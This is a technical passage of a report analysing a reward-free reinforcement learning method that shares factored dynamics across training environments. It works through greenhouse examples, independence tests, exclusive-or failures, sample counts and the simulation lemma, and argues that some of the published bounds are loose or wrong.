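The figure of 1.2 million comes from comparing an upper bound with a lower bound, so it isn't a measured break-even point. The lower bound is close to the amount of data actually needed. In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) list an algorithm that matches it, up to logarithms, for environments whose dynamics are the same at every step. They also prove that the data needed grows by a factor of H if the dynamics may change from step to step, but Mutti and colleagues assume that the shared dynamics don't change. The upper bound for sharing is therefore probably the loose one. If a better analysis showed that sharing needs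 no more data than exploring the M training environments one by one, sharing would save data from the fourth environment on. The true threshold in this example could be anywhere from a handful of environments to more than a million.

The two analyses also collect data differently, as Jin and colleagues count trajectories while Mutti and colleagues use a sampler. In the environments in Jin and colleagues' proof, each trajectory contains only one transition whose probabilities the agent does not know. A sampler could draw that transition directly, which lowers the bound for separate exploration by a factor of H and moves the threshold to 12 million.

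The comparison changes when the environments have features. With 20 two-valued state features that have at most two shared parents each, and still with M = 3, H = 10 and A = 4, the rate that Mutti and colleagues give for environments with features is about 8 × 10¹⁴/ε². The rate for exploring a single environment without using its features is about 4 × 10¹⁵/ε². The sparse graph accounts for this reduction, which appears even for a family of one environment, so an agent that learned a sparse graph in each environment separately could achieve much of it too.

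### Choosing environments instead of drawing them

Mutti and colleagues suggest selecting the training environments actively with ideas from experimental design, the study of which interventions reveal a causal graph fastest. In *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020) aim to find the direct causes of one variable with as few experiments as possible. In *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025), each intervention eliminates the candidate graphs that conflict with its result, and the method picks the next intervention to eliminate as many of the remaining graphs as it can. *Amortized Active Causal Induction with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains a policy to choose the interventions and tests it on 100 simulated causal models not used in training.

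Mutti and colleagues need to choose between systems rather than what to change within one, but the idea of shrinking a list still applies. The agent could keep a list of the arrows present in every environment so far and go next to the environment likely to lack the most of them. If it can always find one that lacks at least half of the remaining non-universal arrows, 20 such arrows shrink to 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0, so it needs five environments instead of 17 random ones. To choose this way, the agent needs some advance knowledge of each environment, such as which greenhouses are damp.

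Within reinforcement learning, the main line of work is unsupervised environment design, which *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes as generating training environments that adapt to the agent's abilities. Most such methods need a reward during training. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, present an algorithm called WAKER that does not. Like Mutti and colleagues, they aim for a small planning loss in the worst environment, whatever reward is given later. They prove that this loss is bounded by a constant times the largest expected error of the learned model in any environment. WAKER therefore collects more data in environments where the model's error seems largest, judging by the disagreement between several trained copies of the model. One time in five it picks an environment at random, so that it keeps sampling all of them.

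In one test, Rigter and colleagues had a simulated car sort coloured blocks and averaged its score over the worst 10 of 100 random environments. The car averaged 0.89 with WAKER, 0.67 when its training environments were chosen uniformly at random, and 0.04 when it practised only in the most complex environment. It seems useful to practise more in complex environments, but not exclusively.

The same strategy could backfire in the method of Mutti and colleagues, because the shared dynamics are a single average, which extra data from one environment can skew. Extra data from one environment need not distort WAKER's predictions for another, because its model has a memory and can identify the current environment. Suppose the agent in Mutti and colleagues' method trains in a bright, a dim and an ordinary greenhouse, whose values of b (0.05, −0.05 and 0) average to zero, but takes 80% of its draws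 from the bright one and 10% from each of the others. If it pools all the draws, its estimate is too high by 0.035. It can avoid this error by averaging within each greenhouse first and then weighting the three averages equally.

The gain from active selection over random selection varies. Cho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, train separate policies in up to 15 environments and use the best one in each target environment. They assume that a policy's performance falls in proportion to the target's distance from the training environment, and they choose each new training environment for the improvement they expect from it across the whole range. On 12 simulated control problems, their method had an average normalized score of 0.900, compared with 0.890 for random selection and 0.930 for an idealized selector that knew all the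 results in advance. The method needed up to 43 times fewer samples than standard training, but most of the gain in final score came from training several policies rather than from choosing the environments well. It handles only one varying quantity at a time, such as the mass of a cart.

*Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) uses a model learned from existing recordings to generate the training environments. Its agents did well in real test environments that they had not seen. Such a generator would help with diversity only if it could produce environments that really lack a local dependency, which is doubtful if every recording contains that dependency.

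None of these methods is designed for diversity and evenness as Mutti and colleagues define them. Knowledge of how the dynamics vary can also replace additional environments. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, consider generalization from a few environments impossible without enough structure and prior information. Their agent practises in only one environment, but it also observes how the transition probabilities and rewards would change if a parameter such as friction changed slightly. For smooth dynamics, the error in its value estimates grows with the square of the distance from the training environment. In the greenhouses that differ in light, an agent that had practised only at b = 0 could use this information to compute the dynamics of all the others exactly, because the chance of a healthy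 plant rises one for one with b, but it would need to know b on arrival.

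## Learning which variables affect which

Once the agent has its training environments and a sampler for each, it must find out which of today's features affect which of tomorrow's. Mutti and colleagues give a short procedure for this, their Algorithm 2, which the agent runs separately in each environment:

1. The agent sets all current state and action features uniformly at random, and the sampler returns a next state. It does this K times.
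2. For every pair of a current feature and a next-state feature, the agent tests whether the two are independent in these K draws.
3. It adds an arrow for every pair that the test finds dependent.

The agent then keeps only the arrows that appear in all M graphs. This intersection is its estimate of the shared graph.

### Testing a pair of features

A greenhouse has three current features and two next-state features, so there are six pairs to test. One pair is watering and tomorrow's soil. The agent waters in half of the draws, and the soil is then wet with probability 0.9, compared with 0.2 otherwise. "Watered and wet" therefore makes up 45% of the draws, "watered and dry" 5%, "unwatered and wet" 10% and "unwatered and dry" 40%. If the two features were independent, with the same overall frequencies, these shares would be 27.5%, 22.5%, 27.5% and 22.5%. Each share differs by 17.5 points,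 which gives an L1 distance of 0.7. We call this distance the strength of the dependence. When both features have two values and the current feature's values are drawn equally often, it equals the change in probability that the current feature causes, here 0.9 − 0.2.

| Pair | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering → tomorrow's soil | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Soil → tomorrow's plant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
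| Watering → tomorrow's plant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Each of the other three pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mutti and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest independent distribution of any kind, which lowers the three strengths to about 0.58, 0.43 and 0.09.

The test comes from *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2020). It compares real pairs with mixed pairs, which combine the watering from one draw with the soil from another, so the two values are independent. The agent collects two batches of each kind and counts how often each combination occurs in each batch. It then adds up the differences between real and mixed batches and subtracts the differences between batches of the same kind. The result averages zero if the features are independent, and close to 1,300 for watering and soil with 1,000 pairs per batch.

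The user chooses a threshold ε and a probability of error δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test returns "independent" if the features are independent, and "dependent" if they are at least ε away from independence. For two features with n values each, the number of draws is, up to a constant,

n · log^(1/3)(1/δ) / ε^(4/3) + (n · log^(1/2)(1/δ) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Diakonikolas and colleagues also prove that no test can use fewer samples, except by a constant factor. Mutti and colleagues round this number up to n · log(1/δ)/ε².

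All the tests in an environment can use the same K draws. For the whole graph to be right with probability 1 − δ, each test's share of the error must be δ divided by the number of pairs. Mutti and colleagues arrive at

K = O( n · log(d_S² · d_A / δ) / ε² ).

The number of pairs is d_S(d_S + d_A), which is 6 for a greenhouse, while the paper's formula gives 4. The difference hardly matters because the number of pairs appears inside a logarithm. With 20 state features and 4 action features there are 480 pairs, and with ten times as many of each there are 48,000. At δ = 0.05, the larger problem needs only about 50% more draws.

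### Choosing the threshold

With a lower threshold, the method finds weaker dependencies but needs more draws. The table assumes three training environments, an overall δ of 0.05 split as in Mutti and colleagues' paper, and a hidden constant of 1.

| Threshold | Draws per greenhouse | Arrows the test reliably finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 41 | Watering → soil |
| 0.2 | 310 | Also soil → plant |
| 0.05 | 4,900 | Also watering → plant, in environments 1 and 2 |

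With a threshold of 0.55, the agent may miss the arrow from soil to plant. Its model would then predict a 55% chance that the plant is healthy whatever the soil is like, so the agent would have no reason to water. With a threshold of 0.2 or 0.05, it gets the right shared graph. At 0.05 it also detects the direct effect of watering in environments 1 and 2, but environment 3 lacks that arrow, so the intersection removes it.

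If the agent practised only in environments 1 and 2, a threshold of 0.05 would put the local arrow into the shared graph. A threshold of 0.2 might leave it out, but the test gives no guarantee for strengths between zero and the threshold. Theorem 4.6 of Mutti and colleagues states that the procedure returns exactly the arrows above the threshold, but their test ensures only that the graph has every arrow above the threshold and none between independent features. With two-valued features, the agent can narrow the range of strengths that has no guarantee by estimating each strength directly.

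In the paper's simulation, each artificial person gets random noise on every coefficient, including those that are zero in the shared dynamics, so caffeine affects everyone's weight at least slightly. The procedure still recovered the intended graph as the number of draws grew, presumably because these personal effects were too weak for the test to detect.

The right threshold depends on how much error the missed arrows cause. Mutti and colleagues state in Lemma A.1 that leaving out every arrow weaker than ε changes the next-state distribution by at most d_S · Z · ε in L1 distance. Their proof removes the weak arrows one at a time. Each removal is supposed to change the distribution of one next-state feature by at most ε, and each of the d_S features can lose at most Z arrows. To learn the shared dynamics to within a distance e, they therefore set the threshold to e/(3 · d_S · Z), which leaves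 two thirds of the allowed error for the other steps. In the greenhouses, e was 0.0005 for a planning error of half a healthy day, so the threshold is about 0.00008. With that threshold, the formula gives a sample size of about 1.8 billion draws per greenhouse.

The shared graph includes an arrow, true or false, only if it appears in all M environments' graphs. Missing a true arrow in one environment is enough to leave it out, so each environment is allowed only a share of the total error probability.

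### Direction from the order of time

A dependence between two features measured on the same day does not show which affects which. If wet soil and healthy plants go together, the soil may help the plants or the plants may keep the soil moist. Passive data generally leave the direction of some arrows in a causal graph undetermined. In the model of Mutti and colleagues, all arrows run from today to tomorrow, so an agent that knows which pairs are connected knows the whole graph. This is why passive observation is enough in their Proposition 1.

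Besides the order of time, the proposition requires, among other things, that no hidden variable affects both a current feature and a next-state feature, as age did in the clinic. A sampler removes this problem, but hidden variables also limit the method in ways that a sampler cannot fix.

The method also assumes that next-state features don't affect one another within a step. Suppose the plant responds to the soil within a day, so that it is healthy tomorrow with probability 0.8 if the soil is wet *tomorrow* and 0.3 if it is dry. Watering then raises the plant's chance of being healthy from 0.40 to 0.75, and the agent adds an arrow from watering to plant with strength 0.35. Watering does affect the plant, but through tomorrow's soil, and a model that treats tomorrow's soil and plant as independent given today's state and action cannot represent this. After a day without watering, the best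 such model is at L1 distance 0.2 from the true distribution. Shorter time steps would help. Allowing arrows between tomorrow's features would also help, but the agent would again have to work out which way they point.

Finally, dependencies must not cancel out. This condition, called faithfulness, is the most important one for Algorithm 2 because a sampler does nothing to ensure it.

### A dependence that no pair reveals

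Imagine a plant that thrives if dry soil gets water or wet soil is left alone, and suffers otherwise.

| Chance of a healthy plant tomorrow | Agent waters | Agent does not water |
|---|---|---|
| Soil wet | 0 | 1 |
| Soil dry | 1 | 0 |

This is an exclusive-or, meaning that the plant is healthy if exactly one of two conditions holds. In uniform draws, half of the watered plants are healthy, and so are half of the unwatered ones. The same is true after wet soil and after dry soil. Health is therefore exactly independent of watering and of soil moisture when each is considered alone, so Algorithm 2 leaves out both arrows however many draws it has. Hallak, Schnitzler and colleagues (2015), in *Off-policy Model-based Learning under Unknown Factored Dynamics*, had already pointed out that such "XOR like" dependencies can hide the true parents from a method that considers one feature at a time.

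The example shows that Lemma A.1 is false as stated (a step worked in this text). With two next-state features, Z = 2 and a threshold of 0.05, the lemma bounds the L1 error at 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2. But the error is 1, because without its arrows the model gives the plant an even chance of being healthy in every situation, while the true chance is always 0 or 1. The mistake is in the step that removes the arrows one at a time. This step requires a feature with low strength to have little effect when the other parents are held fixed, but low strength only means that the feature has little effect when the other features vary at random.

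The error also affects the plan. Suppose every greenhouse in the family has this plant, while watering affects the soil as before. The residual is then zero, any training set is diverse and even, and Theorem 4.3 guarantees a planning loss below any chosen ε. But all policies are equally good in the agent's model, so the planning oracle may return "always water". Starting from wet soil and a healthy plant, this policy has an expected reward of 1.3 over five days, compared with 5 for the best policy.

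The lemma fails even if the exclusive-or has no arrows in Mutti and colleagues' sense. It may have none, because they define an arrow by "conditional dependence" without saying conditional on what. The residual would then be at least 1, and the theorem would guarantee almost nothing. But if the chance of a healthy plant on wet, watered soil is raised from 0 to 0.02, soil and watering each have a strength of 0.01. Both arrows then exist on any reading, and a threshold of 0.05 can still miss them, leaving an error of about 1.

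Exact cancellation is unlikely if the probabilities are random. Hallak and colleagues tested a one-feature-at-a-time method in random environments with 20 two-valued features, each with one to four parents, and random probability tables. It estimated the value of a policy only slightly less accurately than a method that knew the true parents. But systems in which the right action depends on the current state, like the plant that needs neither too much water nor too little, can come close to an exclusive-or because of how they work rather than by chance.

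### Arrows that should not be there

Uniform draws also prevent the opposite mistake of inferring an effect that doesn't exist. They make the current features independent of one another, so a feature with no effect on tomorrow's plant cannot appear to have one just because it is correlated with a feature that does. Ordinary trajectories don't guarantee this independence.

Suppose that in environment 3, where watering has no direct effect on the plant, a gardener waters on 90% of dry days and 10% of wet ones. Over the long run, the soil is wet on 53% of all days, but on 11% of the days when the gardener waters and 91% of the others. The plant is therefore healthy after 36% of watered days and 76% of unwatered ones. A test of this pair finds a dependence of strength 0.40 and adds an arrow from watering to plant. If the gardeners in all the greenhouses have the same habit, this false arrow appears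 in every graph and the intersection does not remove it.

A false arrow does less damage than a missing one. If the agent estimates the plant's chances separately for each combination of soil and watering, it still gets 0.8 for wet soil and 0.3 for dry soil. But it needs enough examples of each combination, and the soil is both wet and watered on only 5% of the gardener's days.

### Tests that hold other features fixed

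In both examples, the agent can correctly tell whether watering affects the plant's health by testing that pair while holding other features fixed. For the exclusive-or plant, it looks only at draws with wet soil, where watering changes the chance of health from 1 to 0. In the gardener's records, it looks only at dry days, where the chance of health is 30% with or without water.

With uniform draws, the agent should keep an arrow if the pair is dependent for at least one choice of features to hold fixed, but with recorded trajectories, it should drop an arrow if the pair becomes independent for at least one choice. The PC algorithm, a standard method for learning causal graphs, uses the second rule, so it would delete both arrows of the exclusive-or at the first test. Neither rule is reliable for recorded data from a system that contains an exclusive-or.

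The first rule repairs Lemma A.1 because any arrow it drops has little effect, whichever other parents are held fixed. A next-state feature can have up to 2Z parents in its own environment, so the agent must hold up to 2Z − 1 other features fixed. The figures that follow are this report's own calculations, for 24 current features, 20 next-state features and Z = 2. Each pair of current and next-state features has 2,048 possible sets of other features to hold fixed, which raises the number of tests from 480 to about 983,000. The number of draws rises roughly fifteenfold, because three fixed two-valued features have eight settings that each need their own sample, and because more tests require a smaller error probability in each. This increase is within the order of growth that Mutti and colleagues already allow for learning the shared dynamics, so the repair doesn't change their overall rate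 and mainly adds computing time.

In small cases, a remedy that takes less work is to take a second batch of draws with uneven frequencies. If the soil is wet in 60% of draws and the agent waters in 60%, independently, the exclusive-or plant is healthy after 40% of watered days and 60% of unwatered ones. Both arrows now show up in simple pairwise tests. For an exclusive-or of five features, though, the same 60% frequencies produce a difference of only 0.2⁴ = 0.0016.

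Hallak and colleagues use a greedy version of conditional testing. For each next-state feature, the agent starts with no parents and repeatedly adds the candidate that most changes the predicted distribution, given the parents already chosen. It stops when no remaining candidate changes the distribution enough. In the gardener's records, knowing the soil shifts the plant's distribution by up to 0.53 and knowing the watering shifts it by up to 0.42, so the agent adds the soil first. Once the soil is known, the watering makes no further difference, so the agent leaves it out.

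The greedy method needs few passes through the data, but it works only if true parents stand out more than features merely correlated with them. Hallak and colleagues give an example where this fails because a non-parent shifts the distribution by 2 and a true parent by only 1. Parents must also be informative individually, which rules out the exclusive-or. The agent considers only combinations it has seen often enough. For two-valued features, an accuracy of 0.05 and an error probability of 0.01 per estimate, that means about 19,000 times each.

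### Testing whole sets of parents

Some methods for factored decision processes, which are environments whose transition probabilities are products over features, avoid both mistakes. They rely on the observation that once a set contains all the true parents of a feature, adding other features to the set does not change the predicted distribution. Rosenberg and Mansour (2021), in *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure*, credit this observation to Strehl, Diuk and Littman.

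Rosenberg and Mansour turn this into an elimination rule. The agent lists every set of m current features, where m is an upper limit on the number of parents. It eliminates a set if adding another set of m features changes the estimated probabilities by more than chance can explain. The true set of parents survives with high probability. Any other surviving set must also predict well, because its estimates and the true set's estimates are both close to those from the two sets combined.

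For the exclusive-or plant with m = 2, the candidate pairs are soil and plant, plant and watering, and soil and watering. Adding watering to soil and plant changes the forecast from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as does adding soil to plant and watering. No addition changes the forecasts from soil and watering, so only that pair remains. In the gardener's records with m = 1, watering is ruled out because adding the soil changes its forecasts, and the soil remains.

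Any surviving set is enough for predictions within one environment. Mutti and colleagues would need the smallest one, because they intersect the environments' graphs. With m = 2, the set containing soil and watering would survive in environment 3, even though watering doesn't affect the plant there.

These methods differ in what the user must know beforehand:

- SLF-Rmax, from Strehl, Diuk and Littman (2007), in *Efficient Structure Learning in Factored-State MDPs*, was the first such algorithm with a formal guarantee on the amount of data. It needs the maximum number of parents as an input.
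- Met-Rmax, from Diuk, Li and Leffler, in *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem*, also needs this maximum but gets by with less data.
- LSE-Rmax, from Chakraborty and Stone (2011), in *Structure Learning in Ergodic Factored MDPs*, does not need it. It looks for the smallest set of features that no larger set containing it can improve on. In exchange, the user must supply a planning horizon so long that any plan made without a true parent does noticeably worse.

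All of these methods have to examine sets of features. With 24 current features, there are 276 sets of two and 10,626 sets of four. Comparing every set with every other takes about 76,000 comparisons per next-state feature for sets of two and 113 million for sets of four. The data must also cover the combined values of two sets at a time. If each feature has two values, that means 16 combinations for sets of two and 256 for sets of four. These are worst cases, and a task can need less data in practice. In a simulated stock-trading task, Chakraborty and Stone required only 20 visits per combination, far fewer than in their theory, and LSE-Rmax found the right parents for about 85% of the features within 1,000 steps. It collected about as much reward as an algorithm that knew the graph from the start.

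Even an agent that knew the graph would lose some reward while learning its probabilities. In *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, Osband and Van Roy (2014) assume the graph is known and prove that the reward an agent loses while learning over T steps is at most a multiple of √T. Rosenberg and Mansour prove a bound that grows at the same rate in T when the graph is unknown. They also prove that, in the worst case, the loss grows exponentially with the number of parents even if the graph is known. Learning the graph and learning its probabilities therefore both require the graph to be sparse.

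### How much data any method needs

Recent theory suggests that the logarithm in Algorithm 2's count is right. Gao, Wang and Aragam (2025), in *Optimal structure learning and conditional independence testing*, study graphs in which at most one path connects any two variables, if one ignores the direction of the arrows. They prove that the best possible method needs on the order of

log d / c^α

draws for d variables, where c is the strength of the weakest dependence and α reflects how hard it is to test independence for the type of data. For Gaussian variables α is 2, so a dependence ten times weaker takes a hundred times as many draws, as in Algorithm 2. A version of the PC algorithm achieves this rate. However, Gao and colleagues require connected variables to have a strength of at least c both on their own and with any one other variable held fixed, which excludes the exclusive-or. The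 three training greenhouses have graphs of the permitted kind, but two next-state features that share two parents would already violate the condition.

Weak arrows can take even more draws to learn when time does not give their direction. For Gaussian graphs whose weakest arrow has strength b, *Learning Gaussian DAG Models without Condition Number Bounds* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on the number of draws. Both include a 1/b⁴ term, and they match up to a factor of the number of parents. An arrow ten times weaker could take ten thousand times as many draws. The fourth power probably comes from having to work out the direction, which Algorithm 2 does not need to do.

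The amount of data needed to identify a variable's parents also depends on how many there are. *The Statistical Cost of Causal Discovery with Feedback* (2026) gives a lower bound for linear models in which variables may form loops. The bound's term for finding d parents among p variables is d · log(ep/d), where e is about 2.718. For 24 variables, this term is 7.0 with two parents and 11.2 with four, so under these conditions the data needed grow slightly more slowly than the number of parents.

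An agent with a sampler can also choose its draws as it learns. *FOCUS* (2026) expresses the limit for such learners as an information rate, which is the most information per draw that any mix of interventions can give about the alternative hardest to tell from the truth. Algorithm 2 instead spreads its draws evenly, so it keeps testing the obvious effect of watering on the soil as often as the faint effect on the plant.

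The agent needs no draws for this step if someone already knows the graph. Osband and Van Roy give the example of a production line in which each machine affects only its neighbours. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes work by Lu and co-authors on the case where the graph is only a good approximation. People fix the parents in advance, so the agent needs less data, but its solution stays inexact. In environment 1, for instance, an agent given the shared graph in advance can skip all six tests, but the residual of 0.1 remains.

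## Estimating the shared dynamics and bounding the loss of the plan

Once the agent has the shared graph, it knows that tomorrow's soil depends on watering and tomorrow's plant on today's soil, but not how strongly. Algorithm 3 of Mutti and colleagues fills in the probabilities by counting:

1. The agent takes one next-state feature and lists every combination of values that its parents can have.
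2. For each combination, it sets the parents to those values, draws K′ next states and counts how often each value of the feature occurs.
3. It divides the counts by K′, which gives one row of a probability table.
4. When every feature has a table, the agent multiplies the matching entries to get the probability of a whole next state.

The draws come from a mixture of the training environments, so if the training set is even, the frequencies approach the shared dynamics rather than those of any single greenhouse.

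The greenhouses need only four rows. Suppose the agent takes 100 draws for each.

| Row | Count in 100 draws | Estimate | Shared value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil wet after watering | 88 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Soil wet after no watering | 23 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Plant healthy after wet soil | 82 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Plant healthy after dry soil | 29 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

If the soil is wet today and the agent waters, the estimated probability of wet soil and a healthy plant tomorrow is 0.88 × 0.82 = 0.7216, compared with 0.72 under the shared dynamics. The L1 distance between the estimated and shared distributions over all four possible next states is 0.043.

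### How errors in the tables add up

The L1 distance between two products of distributions is at most the sum of the distances between their factors, because replacing one factor changes the product by at most the distance between the old factor and the new one. In the example, the soil row and the plant row are each off by 0.04, so the product is off by at most 0.08. The whole model is within a distance e of the shared dynamics if every row is within e/d_S.

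This rule can overestimate the distance when there are many features. Suppose 20 independent two-valued features each equal 1 with probability 0.5, and the agent estimates 0.51 for all of them. The 20 distances sum to 0.4, but the distance between the true and estimated joint distributions is only about 0.07.

Mutti and colleagues use an inequality due to Weissman and co-authors to choose the number of draws per row. After K draws of a feature with n values, the probability that the estimated row is off by e or more is at most 2·exp(−K·e²/(2n)). To get all four greenhouse rows within 0.05, with a total failure probability of at most 0.05, the agent needs 4 × ln(160)/0.0025, or about 8,120 draws per row.

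The number of draws needed grows exponentially with the number of parents, because a feature with Z parents has n^Z rows and a draw for one row reveals nothing about the others. No better estimator can avoid this. *Testing Bayesian Networks* (Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2016) shows that learning a network of m two-valued features with at most d parents each takes on the order of 2^d · m/e² draws, up to logarithmic factors, even if the graph is known. This is both an upper and a lower bound.

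The number of draws grows as n^(3Z+1) in Mutti and colleagues' bound, but counting needs only n^(Z+1). Each state and action uses only one row per table, so errors in different rows of the same table don't add up. On a day with wet soil, for example, an error in the row for dry soil does no harm. Their Theorem 4.8 nevertheless requires each row to be within e/(d_S·n^Z), as if the errors did add up. Removing the factor n^Z from this requirement divides the number of draws by n^(2Z), which is 4 in the greenhouses and about a thousand for two-valued features with five parents.

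### From a wrong model to lost reward

The standard tool for the next step is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. It bounds how much a policy's value can differ between two similar models.

Suppose two models have the same rewards, between 0 and 1, and their next-state distributions are within L1 distance λ of each other for every state and action. For a given policy, let D_h be the largest difference, over all states, between its values in the two models from step h onwards.

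This difference has two sources. First, the models may lead to different next states. The rest of the episode is worth between 0 and H − h, so its expected value under the two next-state distributions differs by at most half their distance times this range, or (λ/2)(H − h). Second, even from the same next state the later values may differ, by at most D_{h+1}. Therefore

D_h ≤ (λ/2)(H − h) + D_{h+1}.

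Nothing is left to earn after the last step, so D_{H+1} = 0. Adding up all the steps gives

D_1 ≤ (λ/2) · [(H − 1) + (H − 2) + … + 1 + 0] = λH(H − 1)/4.

With λ = 0.1 and H = 5, this is 0.05 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 0.5. Lobel and Parr (2024) derive the same formula for a finite horizon in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

The planner picks the policy with the highest value in its own model. That model's estimate can be too low for the policy that is really best and too high for the one the planner picks, each by up to λH(H − 1)/4. The planning loss can therefore be as large as λH(H − 1)/2, twice the bound for a fixed policy.

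The agent also has only an estimate of the shared dynamics. If the estimate is within ε′ of them, it is within λ + ε′ of the test environment, and so

planning loss ≤ (λ + ε′) · H(H − 1)/2.

The lemma and the doubling are standard, and their application to the residual is derived here. Like Theorem 4.3, the bound holds for every environment in the family and every reward function at once. It assumes less than the theorem because the argument uses only the L1 distance, so the test environment's dynamics need not be a product over next-state features.

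### Where the published factors come from

For the greenhouses, the simulation lemma limits the loss from the residual to 1.0, while Mutti and colleagues' term 2λH³ · d_S · n^(2Z+1) is 400. The whole difference arises in the proof of their Lemma A.3, where each extra factor comes from a particular step (worked out in this report).

The proof starts by writing the error in a policy's value exactly as a sum of H terms, one per step. Each term measures the effect of one wrong transition, with the later values held fixed. By the argument above, the term for step h is at most (λ/2)(H − h). But Mutti and colleagues also expand the later values, swapping one model for the other at all subsequent steps. Each term then includes the later errors again, even though they already have their own terms in the sum. This increases the bound on a single term to order λH², and the bound on the sum to order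 λH³.

The factor n^(2Z) comes from a technique that Jin and colleagues developed for exploration. Their agent's estimates are accurate only on average over the states it visited, and a later policy may more often visit states where those estimates are poor. Jin and colleagues therefore multiply the average error by the largest possible ratio between the two visiting frequencies. With uniform draws, that ratio is n^Z for a feature with Z parents and n^(2Z) for one with 2Z parents. But here λ limits the error for every state and action, so the average error is also below λ, however often the policy visits each state.

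Another factor of n appears because the proof sums the error over the n values of a feature, even though the L1 distance already includes that sum. The factor d_S appears because the proof counts the full residual once for each next-state feature, although λ bounds the distance for all of them together.

| Step in the proof | Extra factor | In the greenhouses |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the errors of later steps again | H³ instead of H(H − 1)/4 | 25 |
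| Adjusting for how often a policy visits each row | n^(2Z) | 4 |
| Adding up over a feature's values twice | n | 2 |
| Charging the residual to each feature | d_S | 2 |
| All four together | | 400 |

Theorem 4.3 is still true, since its bound is too large rather than too small, but its term for the residual is uninformative in most cases. In the greenhouses, the published term falls below the maximum reward of 5 only if λ is less than 0.00125, so watering may directly change the plant's chances by at most about 0.0006 either way. For 20 two-valued features with two shared parents each and a horizon of 10, λ would have to be below 0.000008. In that case, the simulation lemma gives a bound below the maximum reward whenever λ is less than 0.22.

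The corollary for environments without features has the same problem. Its term, 2λSAH³, is 200 for a greenhouse with four states and two actions.

### How many draws the estimate takes

The same steps inflate the amount of practice. Mutti and colleagues require an estimate within ε′ = ε/(2H³·n^(Z+1)) of the shared dynamics, and their formula for the number of draws in Algorithm 3 is

2 · d_S³ · n^(3Z+1) · ln(2·d_S·n^Z/δ) / ε′².

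Suppose the agent may lose one healthy day to estimation error (ε = 1) and δ = 0.05. Then ε′ has to be 1/1,000, and the formula gives 256 × 5.075 × 1,000,000, or about 1.3 billion draws. By the simulation lemma, ε′ can be as large as 2/(5 × 4) = 0.1, so each of the two rows used for a state and action may be off by 0.05.

| | Published analysis | Simulation lemma and direct counting |
|---|---|---|
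| Required accuracy of the model (L1) | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Required accuracy of each row (L1) | 0.00025 | 0.05 |
| Draws per row | 325 million | 8,120 |
| Draws for all four rows | 1.3 billion | 32,000 |

The required accuracy per row differs by a factor of 200. The number of draws grows with the square of that factor, so by this report's own calculation it differs by a factor of 40,000.

Both totals apply only when the agent already knows the graph. If it has to learn the graph too, Mutti and colleagues reserve a third of the allowed model error and half of δ for Algorithm 3, which raises the totals to about 13 billion and 332,000. The looser requirement also makes the graph easier to learn, because it raises the threshold for detecting an arrow from about 0.00017 to 0.017. Their formula for the independence tests then gives about 44,000 draws per greenhouse instead of 444 million, if the hidden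 constant is 1.

The published order for the whole procedure is M · H⁶ · d_S³ · Z² · n^(5Z+3)/ε². The H⁶ and part of the exponent of n come from the small ε′, while the d_S³ and the rest of the exponent come from Algorithm 3. M and Z² come only from the graph-learning step, which the agent repeats in each training environment and which depends much less on n. Mutti and colleagues bound the sum of the two steps by a single product that takes the larger power of each quantity. Counting directly with the simulation lemma reduces the order for Algorithm 3 alone to H⁴ · d_S³ · n^(Z+1)/ε².

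With 20 two-valued features, two parents per feature, a horizon of 10, and again ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the published formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁵ draws for Algorithm 3, while the direct count gives about 2 × 10⁹.

Two billion draws is still a lot, and many are unnecessary because Algorithm 3 uses each draw for only one feature, although the sampler returns every feature. *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) shows how to reuse draws. If two features have no parents in common, the agent can set both groups of parents at once and use the same draw to fill a row in each table. If one feature's parents include all of another's, the draws for the first also serve the second. Finding the schedule that needs the fewest draws amounts to colouring a graph so that features whose parents conflict get different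 colours.

In the greenhouses, soil and plant have different parents, so draws with wet soil and watering and draws with dry soil and no watering are enough to fill all four rows. This halves the total to about 16,000 draws. A sharper inequality for two-valued features halves it again, to about 8,000.

Lu and colleagues use nearly the same method as Mutti and colleagues. They estimate the factors from counts, multiply them and plan with the resulting model. They study a single environment with discounted rewards, where a reward t steps away is weighted by γ^t and 1/(1 − γ) replaces the horizon. People choose the factors in advance and may leave out weak dependencies. In Lu and colleagues' example, the model ignores the weak influence of a wind farm's output on the next electricity price.

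Like Theorem 4.3, their Theorem 5.1 includes an error that shrinks with more draws and a bias that does not. As in the simulation lemma, the bias grows with the square of the horizon H. The number of draws needed grows as H³, compared with H⁶ for Mutti and colleagues. This is also better than the H⁴ of direct counting, because the proof of Theorem 5.1 bounds the error in the values without going through the L1 distance.

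Lu and colleagues measure the bias by the largest error in the probability of any single next state, which can be tiny when there are many states, even when the model is poor. Suppose one action leads to any of a thousand good states with equal probability and another to any of a thousand bad ones. A model that ignores the action is off by no more than 0.001 for any single state, but it gives no basis for choosing between the two actions. For a bound of this form to hold in general, the error has to be an L1 distance, as in the definition of the residual.

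### What the plan loses in a real greenhouse

The simulation lemma gives the worst case over all environments and rewards. An agent that is paid for healthy plants loses much less.

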